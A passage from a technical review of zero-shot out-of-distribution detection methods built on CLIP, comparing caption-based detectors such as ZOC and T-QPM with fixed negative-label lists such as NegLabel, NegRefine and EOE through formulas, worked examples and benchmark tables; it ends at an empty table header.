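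The factor of 100 is essential. At temperature 1, the boat would score 0.68 and the dog 0.66, both close to two thirds, which is the share of labels that came from the caption.

### Results with short class lists

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC by splitting datasets into known and OOD classes. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the known classes are the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10, and the OOD classes are animals from CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet is a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROC in percent. CLIP+CAC fine-tunes a classifier from CLIP's weights so that images of each known class cluster around a fixed point, then scores new images by their distance from those points.

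| Benchmark | Known classes | OOD classes | CLIP's top softmax | CLIP+CAC | ZOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 80 | 78.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 94.9 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Average | | | 87.3 | 89.9 | 91.0 |

ZOC beat CLIP's top softmax probability on all five benchmarks, by 2.6 to 5 points. The number of OOD classes seems to matter less than how similar they are to the known classes. ZOC reached 97.6% when the known classes were four kinds of vehicle and the OOD classes were 50 kinds of animal. It reached only 93.0% with four OOD classes from CIFAR-10, because the known and OOD classes can both include animals.

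The paper concludes that ZOC outperforms the baselines "by a large margin". The claim is fair for most of the eleven baselines, but not for CLIP+CAC. ZOC's average lead over CLIP+CAC is 1.1 points, the two tie on TinyImageNet, and ZOC loses on CIFAR-100 by 82.1 to 83.5. The CIFAR-100 scores vary by one or two points from split to split, so that loss may be partly due to chance. ZOC has the advantage of needing only the names of the known classes, whereas CLIP+CAC needs labelled images of them.

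ZOC's advantage over CLIP's top softmax is less impressive than it looks, because that baseline is weak. MCM, which did not exist when ZOC was tested, takes the same top probability at a higher temperature. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, got an average AUROC of 74.7% from the top softmax and list MCM at 90.8%. The two figures come from different versions of CLIP, but the temperature probably explains most of such a large gap. ZOC's advantage might have been smaller if MCM had been among the baselines.

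Esmaeilpour and colleagues also report only AUROC, which is a poor guide to how many OOD images ZOC misses. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' detector, which uses a second text encoder trained on prompts such as "a photo without a dog", had an AUROC of 90.1% and an FPR95 of 53.2% on the same kind of CIFAR-10 split. ZOC's AUROC there was three points higher, so its FPR95 was probably lower, but it could still have been large.

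The results also don't show how much the captions contributed. The paper has no ablation (a test that removes one component at a time), on the grounds that ZOC can't work with any part missing. But one could keep the scoring rule and replace each image's caption words with those of another image. If the AUROC barely changed, any long list of extra words would do, and captioning each image would be unnecessary. Later detectors that use a fixed list of extra labels are a version of that experiment.

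Meyer tested ZOC and MCM on a wider range of images, using twelve datasets that include textures, flowers, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Zero-shot detection generally worked when the OOD images were far from the known classes. It worked less well on near-OOD images, where CLIP itself had difficulty telling the classes apart. This limit is to be expected in ZOC, which relies on CLIP to score every word the decoder proposes.

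### Where the words go wrong

The TinyImageNet examples in the paper show errors in both directions. In one split, "espresso" is a known class. COCO captions are rarely that specific, so the decoder tends to write "coffee". For one espresso photograph, "coffee" and the other generated words took so much of the probability that ZOC gave the image a high OOD score even though its class was known. As with "puppy", a filter for identical strings can't prevent this error, because "coffee" is a different, broader word that also describes the cup correctly.

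"Guacamole" is an OOD class in the same split. ZOC correctly gave two guacamole photographs a high score, but in a third the known label "frying pan" got more probability than the generated words, so the score was low. ZOC adds up the probability of every known label, so a known object, or something that looks like one, can make an OOD image pass as in-distribution. A caption such as "an alpaca and a sheepdog in a field" caused the same problem for the maximum version of caption agreement.

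Many tractor images wrongly received low scores because CLIP rated them as similar to "school bus" and "go-kart", both known classes. Koalas were close to "orangutan" and, less obviously, "German shepherd". Skirts caused much less trouble, with more than 40 images scoring between 0.8 and 1. A caption word can raise a tractor image's score only if it fits the image better than "school bus" does. "Tractor" presumably would, but vaguer words such as "vehicle" or "road" may not.

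Esmaeilpour and colleagues mention two limitations of ZOC. Its training corpus is small, which they planned to fix by enlarging it. ZOC also compares each word with the image separately, so it ignores how the words relate to each other, just as a comparison of single nouns does.

### What happens with 1,000 classes

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC with at most 20 known classes, most with everyday names. Ming and colleagues point out that a decoder trained on COCO may do well with CIFAR's classes but will not cover many of ImageNet's. They therefore built a stronger version of ZOC to compare with MCM. It captioned images with ClipCap, which was trained on a much larger set of image descriptions, then extracted the nouns from each caption and deleted those that matched a known class. On ordinary high-resolution photographs, MCM still did better on all four collections of OOD images, even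 with only 20 known classes from ImageNet.

The figures for the full list of 1,000 classes come from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. Their main results table lists the method as ZOC, but the figures are for an upgraded reconstruction described in an appendix. LLaVA described each image, and a program extracted the things it mentioned. Many descriptions of ID images used a different word from the ImageNet label, such as "dog" for an Alaskan malamute, so string matching didn't work as a filter. Jiang and colleagues instead pooled all the extracted words, had ChatGPT remove those similar to an ImageNet label, and used the rest as candidates. Their description doesn't make clear whether each image was compared with only its own words or with the whole pool.

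| OOD images | ZOC (upgraded): AUROC | ZOC (upgraded): FPR95 | MCM: AUROC | MCM: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 86.09 | 87.30 | 94.59 | 32.20 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 81.20 | 81.51 | 92.25 | 38.80 |
| Scenes (Places) | 83.39 | 73.06 | 90.31 | 46.20 |
| Textures | 76.46 | 98.90 | 86.12 | 58.50 |
| Average | 81.79 | 85.19 | 90.82 | 43.93 |

The upgraded ZOC accepted 85% of the OOD images, about twice as many as MCM. The researchers who reported these numbers were presenting a rival method, and there is no sign that they tuned ZOC carefully. But tuning is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and ZOC also did worse than MCM in a separate test by Ming and colleagues.

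The result for textures is especially odd. ZOC accepted 98.9% of them at this threshold, whereas random scores would accept 95%. Yet its AUROC of 76% is well above chance, so it usually gave ID images a lower $S$ than textures. Both results are possible if about one ID image in twenty has an extremely high $S$. Accepting 95% of ID images then requires a threshold high enough to reach that group, and nearly every texture falls below it. Captions that describe ID images with synonyms for their class names would create such a group.

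Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. The captioner may give ID images synonyms or closely related words, which fit the image well and make it look OOD, or it may be unable to name OOD objects missing from its training data. The second explanation fits the original decoder, with its COCO vocabulary, better than LLaVA, which can draw on far more words. Synonyms are the more likely cause of the figures in the table, even after ChatGPT's filtering.

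A long class list makes the synonym problem worse. If the only classes are "cat", "dog" and "horse", few words are near-synonyms of a known class. ImageNet has well over 100 dog breeds, and for each one a captioner might instead use a broader term, an alternative name or the name of a lookalike. A strict filter removes these words but may also remove words that would have identified an OOD animal. If "wolf" is a known class and the filter deletes every similar word, it may also delete "jackal".

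Long lists of known classes also lower ZOC's score $S$ for OOD images, because $S$ depends on the total probability of the known labels. In the boat example, "dog" had a cosine of 0.22 and the score was 0.995. If the list grows to 1,000 classes, still without boats, and 200 of them have a cosine of 0.22 with the image, the score falls to 0.50. No label fits better than "dog" did, but the 200 labels have a combined weight of 200, against 203 for "ship" and "harbor".

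The scoring rule can still work with 1,000 classes if the extra labels are good. Jiang and colleagues also tested Fort and colleagues' approach on the same benchmark, using the true names of all the OOD classes as extra labels. The average FPR95 was 14.69% at temperature 0.01, far better than MCM's, but 64.20% at temperature 1, which confirms that the factor of 100 matters. No real system would have the OOD class names, so this is a best case. But the approach uses the same formula as ZOC, so most of ZOC's trouble on ImageNet comes from the words it generates.

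Wang and colleagues had already called ZOC inflexible and unreliable for long class lists, although they compared it with their own detector only on the CIFAR splits. Researchers then largely stopped generating words for each image. ZOC is the earliest of the four main zero-shot detectors that *NegRefine* (2025) reviews, and the only one with a captioner.

ZOC's published figures therefore reflect old captioners, and a current one would do better on at least some of these images. It could write "tractor" or "guacamole" where the COCO decoder had only vaguer words. It might also write "espresso" for an espresso, which a simple filter would match to a known class and delete. But whenever it writes "coffee" instead, ZOC will count a correct description as evidence that the image is OOD.

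## Text prepared in advance instead of a caption for each image

A captioner has to run on every image, including ordinary images of cats, dogs and horses. If the caption's words serve only as rival labels, as in ZOC, a developer could instead choose those labels once, before any image arrives. CLIP's text encoder turns the labels into vectors, which the program stores, and each new image then requires only some extra cosine similarities.

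NegLabel, Jiang and colleagues' detector, uses 10,000 labels prepared in advance. They report that this adds about a millisecond per image, while a captioner runs a language model once for every word it writes. In published tests with long lists of known classes, the prepared words have also worked much better than captions.

### Ten thousand words that don't fit

NegLabel takes its words from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. It starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives and measures how far each one lies from the known class names. With $g$ for CLIP's text encoder, the distance of a word $w$ from the $K$ class prompts $t_k$ is

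$$d(w)=\operatorname{percentile}_{5\%}\big\{-\cos(g(w),g(t_k))\big\}_{k=1}^{K}.$$

The 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the nearest known classes. Using it instead of the minimum prevents one odd class name from ruling out a good word. NegLabel keeps the 10,000 words with the largest distances, and Jiang and colleagues call these words negative labels. Selecting them takes a few minutes on one graphics card.

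If $s_k$ is the image's cosine with known class $k$ and $n_j$ its cosine with negative label $j$, the score is

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}+\sum_j e^{100\,n_j}}.$$

This is ZOC's formula with a fixed list in place of the caption words, turned round so that a high score means in-distribution.

The idea behind choosing irrelevant words is that an OOD image, which fits the known classes poorly, is slightly more likely than an ID image to match any given word on the list. This small difference adds up over thousands of words. Jiang and colleagues formalize this with a simplified model based on the number of negative labels that match an image. Suppose each label independently matches an ID image with probability 1% and an OOD image with probability 1.5%. With 1,000 labels, the average counts are 10 and 15, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images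 also accepts about half of the OOD images. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 150, and the share of OOD images accepted falls to about 0.3%.

Real words are not independent, and the supply of suitable ones is limited. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes, the FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 negative labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000. A longer list has to include words closer to the known classes, and those words also match in-distribution images.

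A long list also makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose a photograph of a horse has a cosine of 0.28 with "horse" and 0.18 with every negative label except "Kentucky", which reaches 0.29. That one word would cut the score from 0.69 to 0.24. NegLabel therefore divides the list into 100 groups of 100 words, computes a score for each group and averages them. "Kentucky" then lowers only one group's score, and the average falls from 0.995 to 0.988. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, grouping lowered the FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

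They also tried 10,000 words drawn at random from WordNet, without grouping, and got an FPR95 of 34.8%, better than both MCM and the upgraded ZOC on the same images. This is close to the control experiment missing from ZOC's own evaluation, and random words did far better than words from a description. The lists also differed in length and filtering, so the choice of words may not explain the whole difference. But random words probably did better because they rarely fit an ID image well, whereas an accurate caption of an ID image consists of words that do.

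### Which words belong on the list

Choosing the words farthest from the known classes can make near-OOD images harder to detect. "Alpaca" is fairly close to "horse" in text space, so NegLabel would probably leave it off the list for the three-class system. The detector would then have to rely on a word that matches the alpaca less closely, such as "fleece".

Fu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPScope*, keep both ends of the ranking, the 5,000 farthest nouns and the 5,000 nearest. The nearest nouns could well include "alpaca", but also "pony", so CLIPScope doesn't rely on the list alone. Its score is

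$$p=\frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_0}.$$

Here $p_1$ is CLIP's top softmax probability over the known classes, $p_2$ is the NegLabel score without groups, and $p_0$ is the share of earlier images with the same nearest class name as the current image. If CLIP has already labeled many alpacas as horses, $p_0$ is high for "horse", and dividing by it lowers the score of the next image that CLIP calls a horse.

CLIPScope reached an FPR95 of 20.9% on the same ImageNet test, against NegLabel's 25.4%. Most of the gain comes from counting how often each class turns up, and little comes from the prepared words. The words alone ($p_2$) gave an average of about 43%, while $p_1/p_0$, which uses no negative labels, gave about 22%.

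That count may not work as well in real use. ImageNet's test images are spread evenly over the classes, so a class that comes up unusually often is probably attracting OOD images. At a riding school, "horse" would come up often because there are many horses, and CLIPScope would lower the scores of those images. The result also depends on the order of the images. The FPR95 was 22.9% when Fu and colleagues presented all the ID images first, and 18.9% when they presented the OOD images first.

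Ansari, Wang and Xiong took the opposite approach in *NegRefine* and removed words that cause trouble. They started from the list of CSP, an extension of NegLabel that adds phrases made of an adjective and a general noun such as "creature" or "item". In the errors they examined, ID images looked OOD for three reasons:

- A negative label is a kind of known class. One photograph of a daisy had a cosine of 0.319 with "daisy" and 0.342 with "african daisy", because CLIP tends to prefer the more specific term.
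- A negative label is a proper noun that CLIP associates with a known class. A picture of a beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach", although it wasn't taken there.
- The image contains something else as well. A bee on a flower matched "tickseed sunflower" better than "bee".

Ansari and colleagues use a language model for the first two. For each negative label, they ask it whether the label is a proper noun and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten most similar known classes. This removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about a quarter of the list. They found WordNet's own hierarchy of terms unreliable. For example, it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of beneath it.

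For the bee, NegRefine joins the two labels and tests whether the longer phrase fits better. "Bee and tickseed sunflower" has a cosine of 0.344, against 0.319 for the flower alone, which suggests that the bee is really there. If $m$ is the cosine with the joint phrase and $n$ the cosine with the negative label, the extra term is

$$S_{\text{MM}}=\max\frac{e^{100\,m}}{e^{100\,m}+e^{100\,n}},$$

where the maximum runs over the 25 pairs formed from the five best known labels and the five best negative ones. NegRefine adds twice this term to the NegLabel score. For the bee it is about 0.92. In one of the paper's OOD examples, the joint phrase also raised the cosine, by 0.016, which gives 0.83, so the separation is only a matter of degree. The pairs also depend on the image, so the text encoder has new phrases to process at test time.

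On a set of OOD collections with fewer mislabelled images, CSP's FPR95 fell from 34.5% to 31.9% with filtering alone, to 31.7% with the joint phrases alone, and to 30.1% with both.

"Costa rica" points to a more basic weakness in NegLabel, which selects words by comparing text with text but computes its score by comparing text with images. A word can be far from "beach" as text and still match photographs of beaches. Xu, Xu and colleagues question NegLabel's selection rule for this reason. *TINS* (2026) instead selects negative labels by their distance from the average image vector of each known class. This requires some training images of every class, which a system built from class names alone doesn't have.

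Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, found that a raw list of outlier names could make the detector reject most ID images, partly because the list contained synonyms of known classes. They grouped the names into clusters, represented each cluster by its average vector, and discarded the averages closest to a known class. They also kept the names of the test's OOD classes off the list, so that the detector couldn't succeed just because the list contained the answers.

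### Asking a language model for lookalikes

A language model can make good guesses about which unfamiliar objects look like the known ones, information that a dictionary lacks. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses such guesses in a detector called EOE. EOE gives GPT-3.5 the known class names, but no images, and asks it to name other things that look like those classes. For "horse", the answer might include "alpaca" or "deer".

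EOE uses three different prompts:

- For far-OOD images, the model first sorts the known classes into broad categories and then names things that look like those categories but are unrelated to them.
- For near-OOD images, it names a few lookalikes for each known class, three in the main experiments.
- For fine-grained tasks, such as telling known bird species from unknown ones, it names other members of the same group.

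The score rewards the best known class and subtracts part of the best outlier. With $p$ for softmax probabilities over all the labels at temperature 1,

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x)=\max_{k\,\text{known}}p_k-0.25\max_{j\,\text{outlier}}p_j.$$

The guessed class names don't have to match the actual OOD classes. In one test with ten known classes, GPT-3.5 generated the name "submarine", and the OOD images included steam locomotives. CLIP scored the locomotives as more similar to "submarine" than to any known class, so EOE could flag them. Detection got worse when Cao and colleagues asked for arbitrary or visually dissimilar classes instead of ones that look like the known classes.

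With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, EOE had an average FPR95 of 30.1%, compared with 42.8% for MCM. Nearly all of the gain came from plants and scenes. For textures the two were almost equal, at 57.5% and 57.9%, perhaps because names of lookalike objects rarely describe a surface.

EOE has the same trouble with synonyms as ZOC, but a developer can deal with it once, when preparing the outlier names. Cao and colleagues delete names that exactly match a known class, and in one experiment they also deleted names whose cosine similarity with a known class was above 0.85. EOE also requires someone to choose the prompt, which is less convenient because they must know in advance whether the OOD images will be near or far. Even with the far-OOD prompt everywhere, EOE still beat MCM in most cases.

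*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MM-OOD, which also shows pictures to the model that proposes the names. For near-OOD detection, it picks one typical photograph of each known class, the one whose CLIP vector is closest to the class average. LLaVA receives this photograph with the class name and suggests lookalikes. For a husky, the paper's examples are "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda". Unlike EOE, MM-OOD needs images of the known classes for this step.

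The same procedure failed for far-OOD detection. After seeing a photograph of a known class, LLaVA kept proposing things close to that photograph, which is useful for catching a wolf but not a house number. MM-OOD therefore shows it pictures of something else, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 condenses the known classes into a smaller number of main categories, and LLaVA suggests a class that is unlike them.
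2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws that class.
3. LLaVA receives the drawing and proposes a final name that is distinct from the main categories.

The drawing moves LLaVA's suggestions away from the known classes, while a photograph of a husky moves them closer. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest taking half of the names from each procedure if nobody knows which kind of OOD image to expect.

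The benefit is clearest for near-OOD images. When two small sets of ImageNet classes took turns as the known and OOD classes, MM-OOD's average FPR95 was 4.5%, against 6.7% for EOE. The evidence for the far-OOD procedure is weak. With 200 bird species as the known classes, its FPR95 was 3.9%, against 4.3% for random WordNet words. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its best result was 57.3%, against 58.3% for EOE in the same setup. Cao and colleagues had reported 30.1% for EOE with GPT-3.5, so something else in the setup, possibly using LLaVA to propose the names, made a much larger difference than the drawings.

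### Captions as training material

*On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection* (Park, Mok and colleagues, 2023) uses captions before deployment to train a classifier that then runs without any text. The method adapts outlier exposure, an older technique that trains a classifier on both ID images and unrelated images. The classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an unrelated image. Collecting suitable unrelated images is laborious, and the results depend heavily on which ones the developer picks.

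CLIP makes it possible to use sentences instead. Park and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and train a single linear layer that turns a CLIP vector into class probabilities. Text vectors have the same length as image vectors, so the layer accepts both. They tried three kinds of text:

| Level | How they obtain it | Examples for "warplane" | Number of texts for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | A decoder like ZOC's proposes words for ID images | "army", "airport", "airliner" | 1,393 |
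| Description | GPT-3 describes each known class, and the class name is left out | "large and powerful" | 5,800 |
| Caption | BLIP-2 describes ID images | "a silver airplane", "a plane taking off" | 4,561 |

Since the captions describe ID images, many fit a known class too well to serve as outliers. The filter measures how far each caption's vector lies from the average image vector of the nearest known class, accounting for how much the image vectors vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). It is meant to keep the 15% of captions that lie farthest away. However, the printed formula gives the negative of the distance, so a reimplementation that keeps its largest values would select the closest captions.

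A caption that passes the filter is OOD only in the sense that its vector is far from the known classes. "A silver airplane" can still accurately describe a warplane. The word-level filter instead ranks words by their similarity to the images, skips the top ones, keeps those from about 30th to 55th, and removes class names.

Training then minimises two terms. Let $q_k(v)$ be the probability that the layer gives class $k$ for a vector $v$, $f(x)$ CLIP's vector for an image $x$ with class $y$, and $s$ an outlier text:

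$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log q_y(f(x))\big]+0.5\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k\big(g(s)+\varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards the right class for ID images. The second is smallest when every class gets the same probability for an outlier text. The random noise $\varepsilon$ makes up for some of the modality gap between text and image vectors. In the paper's appendix, adding the noise lowered the FPR95 from 64.1% to 58.4% with a smaller version of CLIP. At test time, the detector needs no captioner or word list. It scores an image by $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ are the layer's raw outputs.

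With the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the same four OOD collections as in NegLabel's test, the caption version had an FPR95 of 58.21%, compared with 73.80% for outlier exposure with real images. But Park and colleagues took the second figure from an earlier paper that used a convolutional network instead of CLIP, so the 15.6-point difference reflects a change of network as well as a change of outliers. A fairer way to measure what the captions contribute is to compare the caption version with Park and colleagues' own classifier without any outliers, which had an FPR95 of 93.9%.

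They also compared images with text on the same CLIP classifier. With 20 ImageNet classes known and ten others as OOD, outlier images gave an average FPR95 of 24.6%, and the class names of the same image collections gave 16.1%. Across collections, the results ranged from 13.6% to 36.2% with images but only from 13.4% to 19.6% with class names. When the two sets of classes were swapped, images did better, at 6.4% against 9.4%, though the results with text still varied less.

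Full captions did only slightly better than single words, at 58.2% against 59.6%. Repeated runs of the caption version varied by about 1.3 points, so the gap could be due to chance. On bird species, captions did worst of the three, at 85.9%.

### How prepared text compares with captions on ImageNet

The table gives average FPR95 in percent for detectors that use CLIP ViT-B/16, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes. The first column of results covers the four collections in NegLabel's test (plants, two sets of scenes, and textures), and the second covers the four that *NegRefine* uses.

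| Detector | Source of the extra text | Older collections | Cleaner collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC, upgraded | A caption of each test image | 85.2 | 80.2 |
| MCM | None | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| Textual outlier exposure | Captions of ID images, in training only | 58.2 | – |
| MM-OOD | LLaVA, shown generated images | 57.3 | – |
| EOE | GPT-3.5 | 30.1 | – |
| NegLabel | WordNet | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| CLIPScope | WordNet, plus class counts | 20.9 | – |
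| NegRefine | WordNet, after filtering | – | 30.1 |

The older collections contain many images that aren't really OOD. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check of 400 images per dataset, in which 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the textures belonged to an ImageNet class. They found 26.2% in SUN, the other set of scenes. A detector that correctly accepts these images gets a lower score, so small differences in that column mean little.

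The gap between ZOC and the fixed lists is too large for such errors to explain, and it persists on the cleaner collections. On these, ZOC still accepted 80% of the OOD images when Ansari and colleagues gave it captions from BLIP, a more advanced captioner than ZOC's original decoder.

Methods that use fixed lists also miss many OOD images. On NINCO, the hardest of the cleaner collections, ZOC accepted 79% of the OOD images, NegLabel 69% and NegRefine 62%. A larger version of CLIP lowered NegRefine's figure to 45%. The encoder matters less on the older collections, where NegLabel accepted an average of 23.8% with a larger CLIP, according to *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026).

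### When a caption might still be worth its cost

One advantage of a prepared list is that someone can read it before deployment. If "costa rica" causes false alarms on beaches, deleting it fixes the problem for every later image. The list also stays the same when the pictures change. When Ansari and colleagues replaced the ID photographs with sketches of the same classes, NegLabel's FPR95 rose only from 35.1% to 36.6%.

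Preparing the text also takes computation. NegRefine's filter uses a language model to answer up to 11 questions for each of about 8,500 labels, which means tens of thousands of short answers, and changing the class list means repeating part of the work. Captioning each image could take less computation for a system that processes only a few thousand images before its classes change, but the fixed list takes far less for a camera that runs all day.

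A fixed list does worst when it contains neither the object's name nor the name of something that looks much like it. Cao and colleagues measured this effect by giving EOE the true names of the OOD classes instead of names generated by GPT-3.5. On the two small sets of ImageNet classes, the FPR95 fell from 9.1% to 0.2%. With all 1,000 classes known, it fell from 30.2% to 13.2% on Places and from 57.5% to 24.3% on textures. A captioner could in principle achieve most of that improvement if it named every OOD object correctly and never gave an ID image a rival name.

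For bird species, the detector still accepted 61% of the OOD images even when given their true names, because CLIP often can't match a photograph to the right species. A better captioner would not help a detector that uses CLIP to compare captions with the image. It might help one that compares a caption such as "ovenbird" with the known species names as text, if the captioner can recognise an ovenbird.

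## Combining caption scores with image scores

A detector can compute one score from the image and another from the caption, and add them. T-QPM (temporal quadruple-pattern matching), by Naiknaware and Sekeh, takes this approach further than most by computing two scores from the image and two from the caption, then combining all four into one number.

The two image scores extend an earlier detector, DPM, which Zhang, Xu and Xiang introduced in *Vision-Language Dual-Pattern Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argued that CLIP-based detectors used only the names of the known classes, which are half of what a developer knows about them. DPM also stores a summary of how CLIP responds to ID images, and it compares each new image with both the names and the summary. Unlike MCM, it therefore needs images of the known classes. T-QPM keeps both comparisons and also applies them to the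 caption.

### The four scores

T-QPM is meant for systems whose known classes stay the same while pictures of them change over the years. It divides time into steps and receives new labelled ID images at each step, but CLIP's encoders never change.

For each class $k$, T-QPM averages the text vectors of several prompts into one vector $u_k$ of length 1. CLIP's image encoder gives a vector $v$ for the whole image and one vector for each patch. T-QPM averages the patch vectors into $v_k$, giving more weight to patches that resemble the name of class $k$. The match between image and class is

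$$z_k(x)=(v+0.2\,v_k)\cdot u_k.$$

A softmax at temperature 1 turns the $K$ matches into probabilities $p(x)$. Averaging these over the training images of class $k$ at time step $t$ gives the class's typical pattern, $\mu_{k,t}$. In the three-class system, the typical pattern for horses might be 32.2% "cat", 32.5% "dog" and 35.2% "horse". T-QPM measures how far a new pattern lies from a typical one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

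$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\log\frac{p_j}{\mu_j},$$

which is 0 for identical patterns and grows as they diverge.

The caption goes through the same steps. Its text vector $q$, also of length 1, has a cosine $q\cdot u_k$ with each class, and a softmax over these cosines gives the probabilities $p^{\text{cap}}$. The four scores are:

- Image against class names: $I_{\text{name}}=\max_k z_k(x)$
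- Image against typical patterns: $I_{\text{typ}}=-\min_k \mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,\mu_{k,t})$
- Caption against class names: $C_{\text{name}}=\max_k q\cdot u_k$
- Caption against typical patterns: $C_{\text{typ}}=-\min_k \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{cap}}\,\|\,\mu_{k,t})$

$C_{\text{name}}$ is the maximum version of caption agreement from the basic test, apart from the averaging over prompts.

$C_{\text{typ}}$ is harder to interpret, because it compares a pattern of text–text cosines with one of image–text cosines. In the invented example from the basic test, "a horse standing in a field" had cosines of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.84 with "cat", "dog" and "horse". Its probabilities are 30.4%, 31.0% and 38.6%, and their divergence from the typical horse pattern is 0.0025. "An alpaca standing in a field" gives 31.8%, 33.1% and 35.1%, with a divergence of 0.0001. The alpaca's caption therefore counts as more typical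 of a horse than the horse's own caption, because text–text cosines are more spread out than image–text ones.

### Weights and threshold

The fused score is

$$S=I_{\text{name}}+\beta\,I_{\text{typ}}-\gamma\,C_{\text{name}}-\eta\,C_{\text{typ}},$$

and a high $S$ means ID. The developer sets $\gamma$ by hand. Training sets $\beta$ and $\eta$, and a formula keeps both positive, so training can change the size of each term but not its sign.

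The training loss has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{ID}}+0.5\,L_{\text{COV}}+L_{\text{TEMP}}.$$

$L_{\text{ID}}$ is an ordinary classification loss on clean ID images and their blurred or compressed copies. $L_{\text{COV}}$ is the average difference between the fused scores of an image and its corrupted copy. $L_{\text{TEMP}}$ penalises changes between consecutive time steps in the share of ID images above the threshold.

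None of these losses measures how well the detector separates ID from OOD images. $L_{\text{ID}}$ doesn't contain $\beta$ or $\eta$. If the corrupted copy keeps the original's caption, the caption terms cancel out of $L_{\text{COV}}$, so only $L_{\text{TEMP}}$ can influence $\eta$. The learned weights should therefore make the scores more stable, but any improvement in detection would be a side effect.

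At step 0, T-QPM sets its threshold to the value that 99% of ID training images exceed, and it keeps that threshold for all later steps. The published results are FPR95 and AUROC, which don't depend on this threshold, so they don't measure how well it works.

### Why T-QPM subtracts caption agreement

T-QPM subtracts both caption scores, so caption agreement makes an image look more OOD. This is the reverse of the basic test. Naiknaware and Sekeh reason that strong agreement can indicate an OOD image whose description overlaps with the known classes but whose visual content does not. An example would be a photograph of a saddle captioned "a saddle for a horse" when "horse" is a known class.

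The following table shows how the sign affects the totals for two photographs from the running example, each with two different captions. The cosines are invented and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The table leaves out the two typicality terms, which would change the totals by only about 0.001.

| Photograph | Animal in the caption | Image with "horse" | Caption with "horse" | Score if subtracted | Score if added |
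|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | horse | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.196 | 0.364 |
| Horse | alpaca | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
| Alpaca | alpaca | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.181 | 0.319 |
| Alpaca | horse | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.166 | 0.334 |

When the system subtracts the caption score and uses a threshold of 0.20, it rejects the horse photograph if the caption is right but accepts it if the caption calls the horse an alpaca. Subtraction also narrows the gap between the two correctly captioned animals, from 0.030 in their image scores to 0.015 in their fused scores. Adding the caption score would widen the gap to 0.045.

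Subtracting the caption score helps only if it lowers the saddle image's score more than the horse image's. If both captions match "horse" equally well, subtraction lowers both combined scores by the same amount and only the image scores can distinguish the two images, so the saddle example alone doesn't justify subtraction.

Probability theory gives a general rule for choosing the sign. Let $s$ be the image score and $a$ the caption agreement. The best possible way to combine them is the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm splits into two parts:

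$$\log\frac{P(s,a\mid\text{ID})}{P(s,a\mid\text{OOD})}=\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{ID})}{P(s\mid\text{OOD})}+\log\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{ID})}{P(a\mid s,\text{OOD})}.$$

The last term is the caption's contribution once the image score is known. Adding caption agreement to the image score is justified if, among images with the same image score, in-distribution images tend to have captions that match the class names better. This should normally hold when one captioner describes every image in the same way and usually names the main object.

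Subtracting the caption score is right if the OOD images have the better-matching captions. Suppose the ID photographs come from holiday albums, with captions such as "day three of our trip", and the OOD photographs from a catalogue that lists everything in view. The horse's caption might then have a cosine of 0.55 with "horse", while the alpaca's caption might have a cosine of 0.75 because it mentions a horse in the background. Subtraction would give the horse 0.225 and the alpaca 0.175, a gap of 0.050.

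A developer can't find the right sign from ID images alone, because the sign also depends on the captions of OOD images. It differs even between closely related papers. SABRE, which shares an author with T-QPM, treats low agreement as evidence that an image is OOD.

### What the experiments found

Naiknaware and Sekeh used three collections of ID images. CLEAR10 and CLEAR100 contain photographs from ten successive periods, and Core50 contains objects recorded in ten sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. They took the OOD images from five collections of image–text pairs: COCO, Flickr30K, Visual Genome, CC12M (gathered from the web) and a captioned version of ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent at step 2 with CLIP ViT-B/16.

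| OOD images | CLEAR100: DPM | CLEAR100: T-QPM | CLEAR10: DPM | CLEAR10: T-QPM | Core50: DPM | Core50: T-QPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
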